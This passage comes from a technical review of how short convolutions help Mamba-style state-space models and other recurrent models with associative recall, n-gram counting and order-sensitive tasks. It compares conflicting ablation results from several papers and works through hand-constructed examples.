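The paper does not state the sequence length, width or learning rate of these models. The ablations probably used sequences with 64 pairs, the largest number in the study. One-layer attention recalled about one pair per sequence on average, however many there were, and one in 64 is 1.6%, which is close to the 2% result.

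The attention rows show that the previous token has to enter through the keys. A convolution on the keys works like the blended keys that Olsson and colleagues gave their one-layer transformers. In "A 2 C 3 A", it lets the query from the final "A" find the key at "2". With a convolution on the queries only, each key still describes just its own token, so the query can find the first "A", but copying from there returns "A" instead of "2".

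The row for values is harder to explain. The query again finds the first "A", so the value vector there would have to contain "2", the token after it, but a causal convolution supplies only earlier tokens. Okpekpe and Orvieto describe theirs just as a "1D convolution", and if it also reads one token ahead, that would explain all the attention rows. A causal convolution could also work, less directly, if a nonlinearity follows it. Each value vector would then encode a pair, attention would add up the pairs, and the MLP would pick out the one that contains the query.

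In either case, the model has to include the neighbouring token in what it stores, and adding it to the query alone doesn't help. Mamba's convolution meets this condition because it feeds the stored content as well as B_t and C_t. However, the attention rows cannot show that Mamba needs the convolution. Without one, one-layer attention can't combine neighbouring tokens before it compares them, while the scan takes tokens in one at a time and its decay depends on their order. Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that Mamba's ability to recall comes from the scan itself.

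### What a convolution two tokens wide makes possible

The most complete theory of how a Mamba block solves MQAR relies on the convolution throughout. *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* (Huang, Sarabia and colleagues, 2025) proves that one layer of the original Mamba or Mamba-2 can solve the task, and gives weights that do so.

For the original Mamba, each key is a one-hot vector multiplied by 2 and each value a one-hot vector multiplied by 1. Every channel uses the same two taps and the same constant:

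```
x'_t = ReLU( x_(t-1) + 2 x_t - 1 )
```

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and is a close stand-in for SiLU when the inputs are large. What survives depends on the order of the two tokens:

| Previous token, current token | Left of the previous token | Left of the current token |
|---|---|---|
| Key, value | 1 | 1 |
| Value, key | 0 | 3 |
| Value, value | 0 | 1 |
| Key, key | 1 | 3 |

B_t and C_t depend only on the key part of x'_t, and the state doesn't decay. At "2" in "A 2", the scan therefore writes "2" into the column for "A". At "C" in "2 C", the constant has already removed "2", so the scan doesn't write it into the column for "C". When "A" reappears as a query, C_t selects its column, and the output layer ignores the key entries there. If another key comes just before the query, that key's column also contributes to the output, with a third of the weight.

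The earlier hand-worked example separates keys from values by giving them different channels with different taps. Huang and colleagues separate them with one filter for all channels and a threshold. Both constructions store the pair at the value's position, unlike most trained Mambas.

Their Mamba-2 construction is simpler because it uses separate convolutions for B_t, C_t and the stored content, as the public code does. The B_t convolution shifts the sequence by one token, and the other two pass the current token through. At "2", the stored content is "2" and B_t is "A", so no threshold is needed.

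A third construction replaces the selective scan with S4D, whose coefficients don't depend on the input, so B_t and C_t can't select columns. The convolution does part of this selection instead, by making each channel a detector for one ordered pair. The channel for "A 2" is positive only when "2" directly follows "A". The scan sums these detections without decay, and at the query the gate passes only the channels for pairs that start with "A".

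The sizes these solutions need are as follows, for n pairs, V possible values, width D and N state numbers per channel. (O(n) means "grows no faster than in proportion to n".)

| Model | Width D | State numbers N | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | O(n + log V) | n | Not needed |
| Mamba-2 | O(log n + log V) | O(log n) | Not needed |
| Mamba with S4D | O(n log V) | 1 | Needed |

The logarithms come from replacing one-hot vectors with random ones. A space of a few dozen dimensions can hold very many vectors that are almost at right angles to each other, so each can still be told apart from the rest. For Mamba-2, the result can't hold for arbitrarily many pairs at a fixed numerical precision, because the state must distinguish V^n possible assignments of values to keys, but its size, N × D, grows only with logarithms. Huang and colleagues also point out that this solution can fail when most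 of the keys share one value, because the small errors then add up in the same direction.

Dao and Gu saw Mamba-2 do much better than Mamba on MQAR at equal N and could not say why. The difference between the first two rows may help explain this. Separate convolutions let Mamba-2 use short, overlapping keys, whereas this solution for Mamba needs a column per key. Mamba's sensitivity to the learning rate could also account for part of the gap.

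Huang and colleagues also trained one-layer models with 4 to 32 keys and took the best of seven runs for each size. The widths at which training reached 100% accuracy were close to the predicted widths. Mamba did not learn an exact solution when N was smaller than the number of keys.

These results are hard to apply to the data on which the other two teams disagree. Huang and colleagues' task has only as many possible keys as pairs, so each key can have a permanent column. With thousands of possible keys and N around 16, keys must share columns. Arora and colleagues' Mambas still answered more than 90% of queries about 32 pairs correctly.

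Huang and colleagues remove the gate from two of their constructions and input-dependence from the third, but keep a convolution two tokens wide in all three. They prove that the convolution is enough for one layer to do the task, but not that it is necessary. They acknowledge that other solutions may exist and that their theory does not cover training.

### Order from decay alone

As explained earlier, a scan without a convolution can register order only through its decay, and with two blocks the fading trace of the previous token could stand in for tap -1. The first scan can sharpen that trace by comparing two entries that fade at different speeds. If one keeps 0.2 of its content per token and the other 0.1, and both take in every token at full strength, then

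```
10 × (slower entry - faster entry) = x_(t-1) + 0.3 x_(t-2) + 0.07 x_(t-3) + ...
```

The current token cancels out and the previous one dominates.

If keys and values come from separate vocabularies, the scan can do this without any leakage from older tokens, because the step size may depend on the token. In the gate form of the update, h_t = (1 - g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t, let g be 1 at every key and 0.5 at every value:

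| Token | State of the first scan |
|---|---|
| "A" | "A" |
| "2" | half "A", half "2" |
| "C" | "C" |
| "3" | half "C", half "3" |

Each key erases the previous key-value pair from the state, so at each value's position the state holds only that value and its key. The second block can then store them as in the hand-worked example.

Arora and colleagues' Mambas without convolutions had two layers and separate vocabularies, so they could have represented a solution to the task they failed. The failure must come from training, as their success on Treecall already suggested.

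A one-layer model cannot use this solution. The joined pair appears in the scan's output, after the same block has computed B_t, so it cannot determine where the scan writes. The block would have to recover the value from small differences in how far each token's trace has faded, and the right amount of fading changes with the position of the pair. Later components such as an MLP could help, but Okpekpe and Orvieto don't describe how their model recovers the value.

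The decay also has to serve two conflicting purposes, retaining pairs and recording order. Huang and colleagues prove that a token's influence on the state shrinks exponentially with the sum of the step sizes after it. To keep 64 pairs over hundreds of tokens, the state should hardly fade, but then it records little about order. Different channels can fade at different speeds, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

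One of their experiments shows that a scan on its own can track token order poorly. They trained one-layer models with neither convolution nor gate to output the fifth token of a 50-token sequence. The selective scan scored 8%, but 100% when they added each token's position to the input. The task differs from recall, and the models were tiny, but the result makes a lone scan's 98% on MQAR more surprising.

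### The two experiments item by item

| | Arora and colleagues: fails | Okpekpe and Orvieto: 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Document | 32 pairs, a divider, one query | 4, 8, 16 or 64 pairs, then a query for each |
| Vocabulary | 8,192 symbols, keys and values separate | 8,192 symbols, each can be key or value |
| Training data | 100,032 documents, 16 passes | 100,000 documents, 50 passes |
| Answers that count in training | 1.6 million | 20 to 320 million |
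| Width | 16 to 256 | 64 to 2,048 (not given for the ablation) |
| Layers | Two | One |
| Learning rates | 0.00003 to 0.03 | Finer search than in earlier MQAR work |
| Weight decay | None | 0.1 |
| Code | Mamba from the Zoology library | Built on the Zoology library |

(The number of answers is documents times passes times queries.)

Three of these differences make the conflict worse. Separate vocabularies should make recall without a convolution easier, since they allow the clean reset described above, but the models that had them failed. When any token can play either role, even the solution with a convolution has to be more complex. For a related task with shared roles, Huang and colleagues had to double the embedding and alter the scan so that it could erase outdated pairs. The successful model probably also had twice as many pairs to remember. It also had only one layer, though a two-layer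 model can do anything a one-layer model can if one of its layers outputs nothing.

Depth could still matter for training. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that recurrent models benefit much more from width than from depth, and Arora and colleagues' one-layer Mamba did slightly better than their two-layer one. Arora and colleagues don't report results for a one-layer Mamba without a convolution on this task.

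The amount of feedback is a better candidate. With 64 queries per document, Okpekpe and Orvieto's model received 200 times as many graded answers as Arora and colleagues' models, in a similar number of training steps (about 39,000 against 50,000). More answers per step make the training signal less noisy, which could help the model learn a weak regularity like the one in the decay.

Model width may also contribute to the difference. A solution that relies on many channels fading at slightly different speeds could need more than 256 channels, and Okpekpe and Orvieto tested widths up to 2,048. If their ablated model was that wide, the two results might not conflict.

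Okpekpe and Orvieto's findings suggest that the learning rate explains the conflict. Arora and colleagues searched a range spanning a factor of 1,000, which probably included the right region, but they may have missed a narrow band of good values within it. The same search found good settings for Mamba with kernels of two, three and four tokens. Tuning could therefore explain the conflict only if removing the convolution made the band narrower or moved it between the values they tried. That is possible, but nobody seems to have published a curve of performance against learning rate that would show it.

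It is also unclear what the "one-layer" model contains. Okpekpe and Orvieto define a layer as a sequence mixer followed by an MLP and count this as two blocks, while Arora and colleagues' Mamba has no MLP. Yet the ablation table lists the scan with an MLP as a separate variant, which suggests that the ordinary Mamba had none. If the second block was another Mamba block, the model had two scans, and two scans can do the task without a convolution. The parameter counts from the copying experiment are evidence against a second Mamba block. A Mamba block of width 1,024 has about 6.3 million weights in its large projections, so 12 of them have about 75 million, close to the 80 million reported for 12 layers. But the copying models came from a different code base.

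Finally, the convolution may not have been off. Public Mamba code can run the convolution and the scan together as one fused GPU operation, so if only the slower reference path was changed, the convolution would still have run. Nothing in the paper indicates this mistake, and it is less likely because the variant with the scan alone also reaches 98%. Arora and colleagues' result is more secure against this kind of error, because deleting the convolution and shrinking it to one tap both led to failure.

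### A partial repetition

Boesch and Wee (2026) address the disagreement directly in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They compare one-layer models of about 29,000 parameters with and without a four-token convolution. On 32 pairs, a model built like Mamba-2 scored 0.592 with the convolution and 0.151 with a one-token kernel. Trying three learning rates raised the second score only to 0.172.

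Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent architecture that removes what the state already holds under a key before writing there. Tuning raised its score without a convolution from 0.518 to 0.870. With a convolution, it scored 0.999 after tuning, so the convolution's apparent benefit shrank from 0.47 to about 0.13.

This appears to support Arora and colleagues for Mamba and Okpekpe and Orvieto for DeltaNet. But unlike in the other two tasks, the models fill in masked tokens, so the query key apparently comes first and the answer belongs at the mask after it. Without a convolution, C_t at the mask depends only on the mask symbol, so a one-layer Mamba-2 cannot use the key to select a column, however well it has stored the pairs. DeltaNet's update lets the key change the stored content before the mask arrives, which may be why tuning helped it so much more.

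The low score therefore shows that this model needs tap -1 to read, but not whether it also needs the tap to write. Three learning rates could also miss the useful band if it is narrow. Boesch and Wee say that their version of Mamba-2 trains less well than the official code. They report that all their models solved every setting at width 128, but they don't say whether this includes the models without a convolution.

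Another of their experiments weakens the case for feedback as the explanation. On a task with four pairs followed by a long stretch of distractors, training with more graded answers per document succeeded in only one run out of ten. Starting with short distances and lengthening them succeeded in seven out of ten, and adding the extra graded answers did not improve that result. These models had convolutions, so the result may not carry over to models without them.

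### The run that would settle it

The published results aren't enough to determine the cause of the conflict. The models that failed in Arora and colleagues' experiments could have represented a solution, so their failure doesn't show that Mamba needs the convolution in principle. Okpekpe and Orvieto's success without the convolution would be the stronger finding if it holds up, because one success is enough to refute a claim of necessity, but the only evidence for it is a single table row, reported without the experiment's settings.

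The most informative experiment would be to train Okpekpe and Orvieto's one-layer Mamba without a convolution, using their code and model width, on Arora and colleagues' data. It should use a fine grid of learning rates with several seeds each. Before training, one would change a single token and check that the scan's input at the next position stays the same. If that input changes, the convolution is still on and the conflict disappears.

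If the model passes this check and learns the task, Arora and colleagues' failure came from their training set-up, and repeating the run at width 256 would separate the effects of width and learning rate. If it fails, the next run should change only the number of queries per document, from one to 32. If the model then succeeds, that would mean the scan can join neighbouring tokens by itself but needs far more feedback than the convolution to learn to do so.

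## Counting n-grams and detecting ordered patterns in synthetic sequences

Associative recall requires a model to store each pair only once. In ordinary text, short sequences repeat, and it helps to know how often one token has followed another. Researchers have trained small models on data where the only thing to learn is how often each n-gram (a run of n consecutive tokens) occurs, and on other data where the order of neighbouring tokens makes the task harder.

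Such experiments can show that a Mamba block is able to represent n-grams with its convolution. Only evidence from language models trained on ordinary text can show whether those models use the convolution in this way.

### Predicting a random Markov chain

In a Markov chain of order k, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last k tokens. Marco Bondaschi and colleagues generated sequences from such chains in *From Markov to Laplace*, mostly with the symbols 0 and 1. They drew new transition probabilities for every sequence, so a model cannot memorise them and has to estimate them from the earlier tokens in that sequence.

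The best estimate comes from counting. Call the last k tokens the context. Let n be the number of times this context has already occurred with a token after it, and n_j the number of times that token was j. Then

```
P(next = j) = (n_j + β) / (n + S β)
```

where S is the number of symbols. This is the add-constant or Laplace estimator. The constant β depends on how the chains were drawn, and is 1 if all transition probabilities are equally likely. It prevents the estimator from giving a symbol zero probability just because it hasn't appeared yet. On this data, no other predictor has a lower expected loss.

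In the sequence "0 1 0 0 1 1 0" with β = 1, the context is the final "0" if the chain has order 1. Earlier zeros were followed by "1" twice and by "0" once, so the probability that the next symbol is "1" is (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.6. If the chain has order 2, the context is "1 0", which occurred once before and was followed by "0", so the probability is (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), or about 0.33.

### Marking transitions and counting them

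Bondaschi and colleagues prove that one layer can reproduce this estimator exactly for chains of order 1 with any number of symbols. Their theorem concerns a simplified Mamba-2 with a convolution two tokens wide, S state numbers per channel and a width of 2S. The model has no gate, no MLP and no nonlinearity after the convolution, and it divides its outputs by their sum instead of applying the usual softmax.

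The construction works like the hand-worked recall example: B_t is the previous token, the stored content and C_t are the current one, and the state does not decay. Each token therefore adds 1 to the entry in its own row and its predecessor's column, and when a transition repeats, the entry grows:

| Token | Previous token | 0 then 0 | 0 then 1 | 1 then 0 | 1 then 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
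| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

At the final "0", C_t selects the two counts for transitions from 0, which are 1 and 2. The output layer adds β to each, giving 2 and 3, and dividing by their sum gives 0.4 and 0.6.

In this proof the convolution only shifts tokens by one position, and the pair forms when the scan multiplies the stored content by B_t. So a model can count n-grams even if the convolution brings the right tokens together without recognising them as a pair. Without a nonlinearity, the convolution could not recognise the pair, because a weighted sum of two tokens cannot be positive for "0 1" and zero for the other three combinations. This is why the single-channel detector described earlier needs SiLU.

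The simplified models that Bondaschi and colleagues trained were much like the construction. The decay factor A_t settled near 1, the readout gave almost no weight to counts that started from the wrong token, and the constant added to the counts converged to 1, the best value for their data.

With only two symbols, embeddings need two dimensions instead of four, if an arbitrarily small error is allowed. After changing from 0 to 1, the sequence must change back before it can do so again, so the counts of 01 and 10 never differ by more than one, and a model can use one count in place of the other.

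### Kernel width and order

To count the continuations of a context of k tokens, the scan has to receive those tokens and the next token together. A convolution k + 1 tokens wide supplies them. In the experiments, one-layer models learned chains of order k if the kernel was at least this wide and failed if it was narrower. By this rule, Mamba's usual four-token kernel is wide enough for order 3. The convolution for C_t can be one token narrower, because the readout needs only the context.

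The theorem covers only order 1. For higher orders, the rule rests on these experiments and on an argument about sequences that a narrow kernel cannot distinguish. For example, "0 1 0 1 0 1" and "0 0 0 1 1 1" both contain three zeros and three ones, so with a one-token kernel and no decay they leave the same state. Yet the Laplace estimator gives the next "1" a probability of 1/4 after the first sequence and 3/4 after the second.

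This argument assumes a state without decay, so it does not prove that one layer needs a convolution. Still, training seems to fail to find an alternative. Bondaschi and colleagues trained one-layer models without convolutions at widths of 10, 100 and 1,000. The average loss stayed between 0.11 and 0.16 above the optimum, with no improvement at larger widths. They list only one learning rate, 0.001. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that only a narrow range of learning rates works well for recall, so this failure would be more convincing if it persisted across a finer search.

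Widening the kernel is cheap, but the state has to grow much faster. For two symbols, Bondaschi and colleagues prove that any recurrent model whose predictions stay within ε of the Laplace estimator with β = 1 must satisfy

```
d × p  ≥  2^k × (1 - 3ε) × log(1/ε)
```

where d is the number of values in the state and p the bits per value. The bound holds at any depth. With ε = 0.05 it comes to about 29 bits at order 3 and about 3,800 bits at order 10. The reason is that a recurrent model doesn't know which context will come next, so it must keep counts for all 2^k of them. No convolution can relieve the state of this, since the counts come from the whole sequence.

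### What happens without each component

| Model | Layers | Learns the order-1 estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Full Mamba-2 | 1 | Yes |
| Mamba-2 without nonlinearity, gate and MLP | 1 | Yes |
| Mamba-2 without convolutions | 1 | No |
| Mamba-2 without convolutions | 2 | Yes |
| Transformer | 1 | No |
| Transformer with convolutions on queries, keys and values | 1 | Yes |
| Transformer | 2 | Yes, less closely |

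The model in the second row lacks three components but performs as well as the full model, so none of the three is necessary for this task. The convolution, however, is necessary in a one-layer model trained this way.

Two-layer Mambas succeeded on the Markov chains without convolutions. This is relevant to the conflicting results on associative recall, where Arora and colleagues' two-layer Mambas failed without convolutions. The Markov chains have far fewer symbols, and every token counts towards the loss instead of one answer per document. The result fits the suggestion that a Mamba without convolutions needs more feedback, but the tiny vocabulary could explain it equally well.

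Two further experiments support the view that these models count. In one, Bondaschi and colleagues trained a model only on chains with transition probabilities below 0.5 and tested it on chains with probabilities above 0.5. Its prediction was off by 0.378 at the first token, 0.098 after 50 tokens and 0.001 after 300. If the model had only learned which probabilities were typical in training, its error would not have shrunk this way.

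In the other, a special token preceded each new chain, on average once every 100 tokens. The trained model set A_t to 0 at this token and kept it at 1 everywhere else, which erases the old counts when they are no longer useful. In these models, the convolution marks the transitions, and the scan counts them and controls how long the counts are kept.

### Consecutive pairs for regression

The same shift is useful when the sequence consists of measurements instead of symbols. Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Forecasting*, study models that predict the next state of a physical system, such as a damped oscillator, from part of its path. Their model uses linear attention, not Mamba, and applies the same layer repeatedly to improve its prediction. Each position can also read the one after it, which Mamba's causal convolution does not allow.

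If the system is linear, each state is a fixed matrix M times the state before it, and the model has to find M from the examples in its context. This is a regression, and its data points are pairs of consecutive states. Gradient descent on the squared error changes M by

```
η × Σ_t ( x_(t+1) - M x_t ) x_t^T
```

where η is the step size. Linear attention can compute such a sum, because it adds up products of values and keys. But the value and the key in each product come from the same position, and without a convolution that position holds only x_t. Lai and colleagues prove that convolutions two positions wide are enough to fix this. One leaves x_t in the key, and the other puts x_(t+1) minus the current prediction into the value.

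A small example shows why the shift matters. Suppose the context is 1, 2, 4, where each number is twice the one before. With the shift, the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4). Starting from M = 0 with η = 0.2, one step gives M = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, and the prediction after 4 is 8. Without the shift, every number is paired with itself, so the best fit is M = 1 and the model predicts another 4.

If the x_t are one-hot vectors for symbols, the sum of the products x_(t+1) x_t^T is the table of transition counts for a Markov chain. A Mamba scan without decay can also compute this sum.

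Lai and colleagues also trained a 620-parameter model on random eight-dimensional linear systems, initializing its convolutions to pass on a single position unshifted. Averaged over five runs, the learned filters had the shifted form used in the proof. This is unusually direct evidence of how a trained model uses its convolution, but it comes from a different architecture and a task without text.

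### When order gets in the way

Counting transitions requires the scan to receive different inputs for "0 1" and "1 0". Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, examine tasks where this sensitivity to order is a disadvantage. They trained small Mamba-2 models, again with separate scan inputs that all pass through a four-token convolution.

In their first task, each sequence has eight numbers, among them a key followed by two "anchors". Each anchor stands for a shift: 1 for +5, 2 for +1, 3 for -2 and 4 for -8. The model must apply both shifts to the key, so "50 1 2" gives 56. The pair "3 4" is an exception. Its shifts add up to -10, but in the training data it always means -6. The pair "4 3" never occurs in training, and what the model does with it reveals what it has learned:

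| Anchors after the key 50 | In training | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "1 2" | Yes | 56 |
| "3 4" | Yes, as an exception | 44 |
| "4 3", if the model adds up the shifts | No | 40 |
| "4 3", if the model ignores the order of anchors | No | 44 |

Transformers can learn either solution, depending on how large their weights are at the start of training. Mamba added up the shifts in almost all cases where it learned a general rule at all. When Chen and colleagues put a convolution in front of a transformer's attention, the transformer also came to prefer adding. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite result, apparently by mistake.)

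They then tested which part of Mamba combines the key and anchors. First they cut the scan's connections from these three tokens to all later ones, and the answers hardly changed. Next they replaced the convolved vectors at the later tokens with those from a sequence with the anchors "4 3", and nearly all answers changed to the one for "4 3".

Chen and colleagues conclude that the scan plays almost no part. The second experiment is good evidence that the convolved vectors contain the anchors, but the first has the same flaw as the knockout studies of larger models, because the scan could still have carried the key and both anchors from the token after them to the end of the sequence.

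One version of the task isolates the effect of order. In it, "3 4" and "4 3" always mean the same, as do all other reversed pairs, and no set of fixed shifts for single anchors fits the data. A model can therefore answer "4 3" only by inferring it from "3 4". Mamba models with two to six layers learned every pair seen in training but failed on "4 3".

Their explanation is that the convolution gives different results for a sequence and its reverse. For one channel and the tokens v_1 to v_4, the difference between the two results is

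```
(c_1 - c_4)(v_1 - v_4) + (c_2 - c_3)(v_2 - v_3)
```

where c_1 to c_4 are the kernel weights. In the trained models the four taps had nearly unrelated weights across channels, so the difference rarely vanishes.

Setting all kernel weights to 1 in the first task made a five-layer model treat "4 3" like "3 4". This confirms that the unequal weights matter, but it was expected, because with equal weights the convolved vector is the same for both orders at every position whose window includes both anchors. By the formula, a symmetric kernel would also make a four-token sequence indistinguishable from its reverse, but its output would still change under some other reorderings.

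### Matching a sequence with its reverse

In the second task, the model must identify which of several listed sequences has been reversed. Each example lists five of the six possible orders of three different numbers, such as 28, 92 and 37, with an unrelated number after each order, and ends with one of the five in reverse. Chen and colleagues inserted three filler tokens per layer before the reversed sequence so that the convolutions alone could not reach back to the list.

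Mamba reached 100% accuracy on the training data but was no better than chance on new examples. This held for nearly every combination of two to five layers and six sizes of starting weights. A two-layer transformer solved the task.

In four out of five examples, the list also contains the query itself as a decoy. If the query is "37 92 28", the right answer is "28 92 37" and the decoy is "37 92 28". The convolution produces similar vectors for identical sequences, so a scan that matches on these vectors would tend to find the decoy.

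Chen and colleagues fixed the model by making two changes together. They added the unconvolved vectors to the convolved ones, so that both reached the scan, and they added position embeddings. With both changes, the two-layer Mamba did better than the transformer and was well above chance even with numbers that had never occurred in training. In another variant, they multiplied the two sets of vectors instead of adding them.

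Chen and colleagues take the repair as proof that the problem lies in the convolution and not in the scan. The repair shows that the scan can do the matching if it receives suitable input. But an ordinary Mamba could already pass tokens to the scan unmixed by using only tap 0 in some channels, so the architecture doesn't force the failure. Training apparently leads the model to mix neighbouring tokens when that is enough to fit the training data. The position embeddings also complicate the explanation, since Chen and colleagues say they contribute significantly, and in the anchor task position embeddings alone led a two-layer Mamba to the solution that ignores order.

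All these models are small, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether larger ones have the same bias.

### Evidence from language models

Bondaschi and colleagues also trained Mamba-2 models of about 14.5 million parameters on Wikipedia text, removing one component at a time:

| Removed | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.55 | |
| Convolutions | 30.68 | 11% |
| Decay factor A_t | 32.16 | 17% |
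| Nonlinearities | 28.98 | 5% |

The convolution is the most important component on Markov chains, but not on text. A 12-layer model performed almost the same on text with the convolution (perplexity 21.38) as without it (21.46). Bondaschi and colleagues suggest that other layers take over its role, which would be consistent with the finding that two-layer models learned Markov chains without it. (In the text experiments, the paper uses "gating" to mean the decay factor, but elsewhere it means the output gate.)

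Figures like these show how much a model gains from its convolutions, but not what the convolutions compute. Circuit studies come closer to showing that. In the induction circuit that Wang and colleagues found in the language model mamba-130m, the convolution brings an ordered pair together. But their swaps don't show whether any channel responds specifically to the pair or whether the scan combines two separate signals, as in the proof for Markov chains.

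One could look for such channels with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) describes one with 12,288 features for mamba-130m. But its input is the residual stream, where a feature that responds to a two-token phrase could come from a convolution, a scan or several layers together. The autoencoder may also miss stored pairs, as in direct retrieval.

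A study of n-gram detection would have to examine the convolved vectors directly, and published work of this kind is hard to find. Such a study could look for channels or features that respond to "New York" but not to "New" followed by another word or "York" preceded by another word. It could then remove the contribution of tap -1 (the previous token) and check whether the response disappears and whether the model's predictions after "New York" get worse. This would be stronger evidence than training a probe (a small classifier) to identify the previous token from these vectors. The convolution adds a weighted copy of the previous token to every channel, so such a probe might succeed even with random kernel weights.

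## Language models trained with and without short convolutions

Training a language model without its short convolution shows how much its predictions depend on the convolution. In *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers*, Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026) did this with Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, and also added convolutions to a transformer. Each model has about 300 million parameters and was trained on 15 billion tokens of web text. The table gives perplexity on held-out text.

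| Architecture | Without convolution | With four-token convolution | Rise without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 20.26 | 19.30 | 5.0% |
| Transformer | 19.12 | 18.66 | 2.5% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 18.93 | 18.75 | 1.0% |

The rise for Mamba-2 is between the 11% and 0.4% rises that Bondaschi and colleagues measured. The three experiments differ in more than one way, so their results don't form a trend.

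These models could learn to do some of the convolution's work elsewhere, so the rise in perplexity measures only the part that the rest of the model does not replace. Gated DeltaNet's perplexity may rise so little because its update can do much of the convolution's work, not because local mixing is less important in that model.

The benefit doesn't show up in benchmark scores at this size. Mamba-2 averaged 46.41% over 11 tasks without the convolution and 45.78% with it.

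### Canon layers

Benchmark scores of small language models can change by several points when only the random seed changes. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore compared architectures on synthetic skills, where the differences are much larger. The study's main subject is the Canon layer, a short convolution that fits into any architecture. (In a musical canon, several voices play the same melody at fixed delays.) For each channel it computes

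```
h'_t = h_t + w_0 h_t + w_-1 h_(t-1) + w_-2 h_(t-2) + w_-3 h_(t-3)
```

A Canon layer can sit before the attention or scan (position A), on its projected inputs (B), before the MLP (C) or inside the MLP (D). Mamba-2's own convolution is close to a B layer, but it covers fewer channels, lacks the separate h_t term and passes its output through SiLU.

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
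| Depo | Follow k links through a shuffled list such as "A to C, C to B" |
| Brevo | List everything that one item in a dependency graph depends on |
| Capo | Memorise invented biographies after 100 exposures to each |
| Mano | Solve nested arithmetic modulo 23 without writing down steps |
| Lano | Produce long sentences that follow an artificial grammar |

With k = 1, Depo is ordinary associative recall.

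Gated linear attention (GLA) keeps a fixed-size state much like Mamba-2's, but its original version has no convolution and could follow only one link. With Canon layers, GLA followed four links, handled about twice the breadth of dependencies and solved expressions more than twice as long. These results matched or exceeded Mamba-2's. When Allen-Zhu removed the convolution from Mamba-2, its results fell to those of the original GLA.

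Allen-Zhu's experiment shows that the convolution matters more to Mamba-2's performance than the differences between its recurrence and GLA's. Without the convolution, Mamba-2 updates its state almost exactly as GLA does, so one would expect the two to perform similarly. Allen-Zhu concludes that the convolution contributes more than the state-space model itself. This is too strong if it means that the scan contributes little, because every linear model in the comparison kept a recurrent state.

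In Gated DeltaNet, by contrast, removing the convolution ruined the results on Mano and Lano but hardly affected Depo and Brevo, the two tasks that require looking things up in the context. Mano contains no pairs to look up, since the arithmetic tables are in the model's weights. The convolution must therefore help with something other than recall there, perhaps with grouping adjacent operators and numbers.

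The convolution can also sit outside the scan's block. Canon layers at A, C and D together matched the built-in convolutions of the linear models. A convolution before an MLP can add information about the previous token to the residual stream, where the next scan can use it. In transformers, even convolutions with fixed random weights helped noticeably. Part of the benefit evidently comes from just having the neighbouring tokens available, and later layers can learn to use the mixture.

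### Faster learning or a new ability

Canon layers also let transformers follow two to four times as many links. Joining adjacent tokens saves at most one attention layer, so it can't explain this increase by itself. Two other results from Allen-Zhu support this conclusion. Canon layers in the first block alone gave only a small part of the gain. In some models, Canon layers barely changed the learning curves for one link but greatly improved those for longer chains.

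Allen-Zhu explains this by proposing that a deep network first learns to follow one link, then two, and so on. For it to learn each further step, the training signal has to adjust what lower layers compute at earlier tokens. Attention can carry that signal back only once it has learned which tokens to attend to, whereas a convolution connects neighbouring tokens from the start. The learning curves fit this account, but they would also fit others, for example that the convolution frees attention heads for other work.

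All architectures had the same limited number of training steps, so the scores reflect how fast a model learns a skill, not whether it could ever learn it. The Mambas that failed at associative recall without a convolution may also have been slow to learn it rather than unable to.

Even with convolutions (Canon layers) in every architecture, the linear models followed only about four links, while transformers followed 8 or 16, depending on the version of Depo. Allen-Zhu attributes the gap to small errors in storing and retrieving, which add up over several links. Lack of space doesn't explain it, since in one setting the list takes less than 1,700 bits, while the states of Mamba-2's 12 layers together hold about 1.2 million numbers.

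In 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, removing the convolution again brought Mamba-2 down to the level of GLA and hardly affected Gated DeltaNet. This agrees with the perplexities that Sieberling and colleagues measured. The sequel, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), extends the work to models with 8 billion parameters, where Canon layers in all four positions add only 0.069% more parameters. According to the paper, these layers spare the state in recurrent models from having to store nearby information.

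### How Mamba-3 does without it

Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, report that a changed recurrence, together with learned constants added to B_t and C_t, can replace the short convolution in language models. For one channel, the two recurrences are

```
Mamba-2:  h_t = α_t h_(t-1) + Δ_t B_t x_t
Mamba-3:  h_t = α_t h_(t-1) + β_t B_(t-1) x_(t-1) + γ_t B_t x_t

β_t = (1 - λ_t) Δ_t α_t        γ_t = λ_t Δ_t
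```

Here α_t is the decay factor, and λ_t is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current input. When λ_t = 1, the formula reduces to Mamba-2's.

The extra term comes from treating the state as changing continuously between tokens. To update the state, the model estimates how much input arrives during each interval. Earlier Mamba models use only the value at the end of the interval, while Mamba-3 uses a weighted average of the values at both ends. The result is a convolution two tokens wide inside the recurrence, with weights that depend on the input.

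A simple case shows how this can stand in for tap -1. Suppose the learned constants dominate B_t and C_t, so that the readout treats all tokens alike, and suppose that Δ is 1 and the state keeps 0.1 of its content per token. The readouts are then

```
Mamba-2:               x_t + 0.1 x_(t-1) + 0.01 x_(t-2) + ...
Mamba-3 with λ = 0:          0.1 x_(t-1) + 0.01 x_(t-2) + ...
```

In Mamba-2 without a convolution, the current token always dominates this sum, but in Mamba-3 it can drop out, leaving mostly the previous token. The constants let the scan pass on a neighbouring token whatever that token is.

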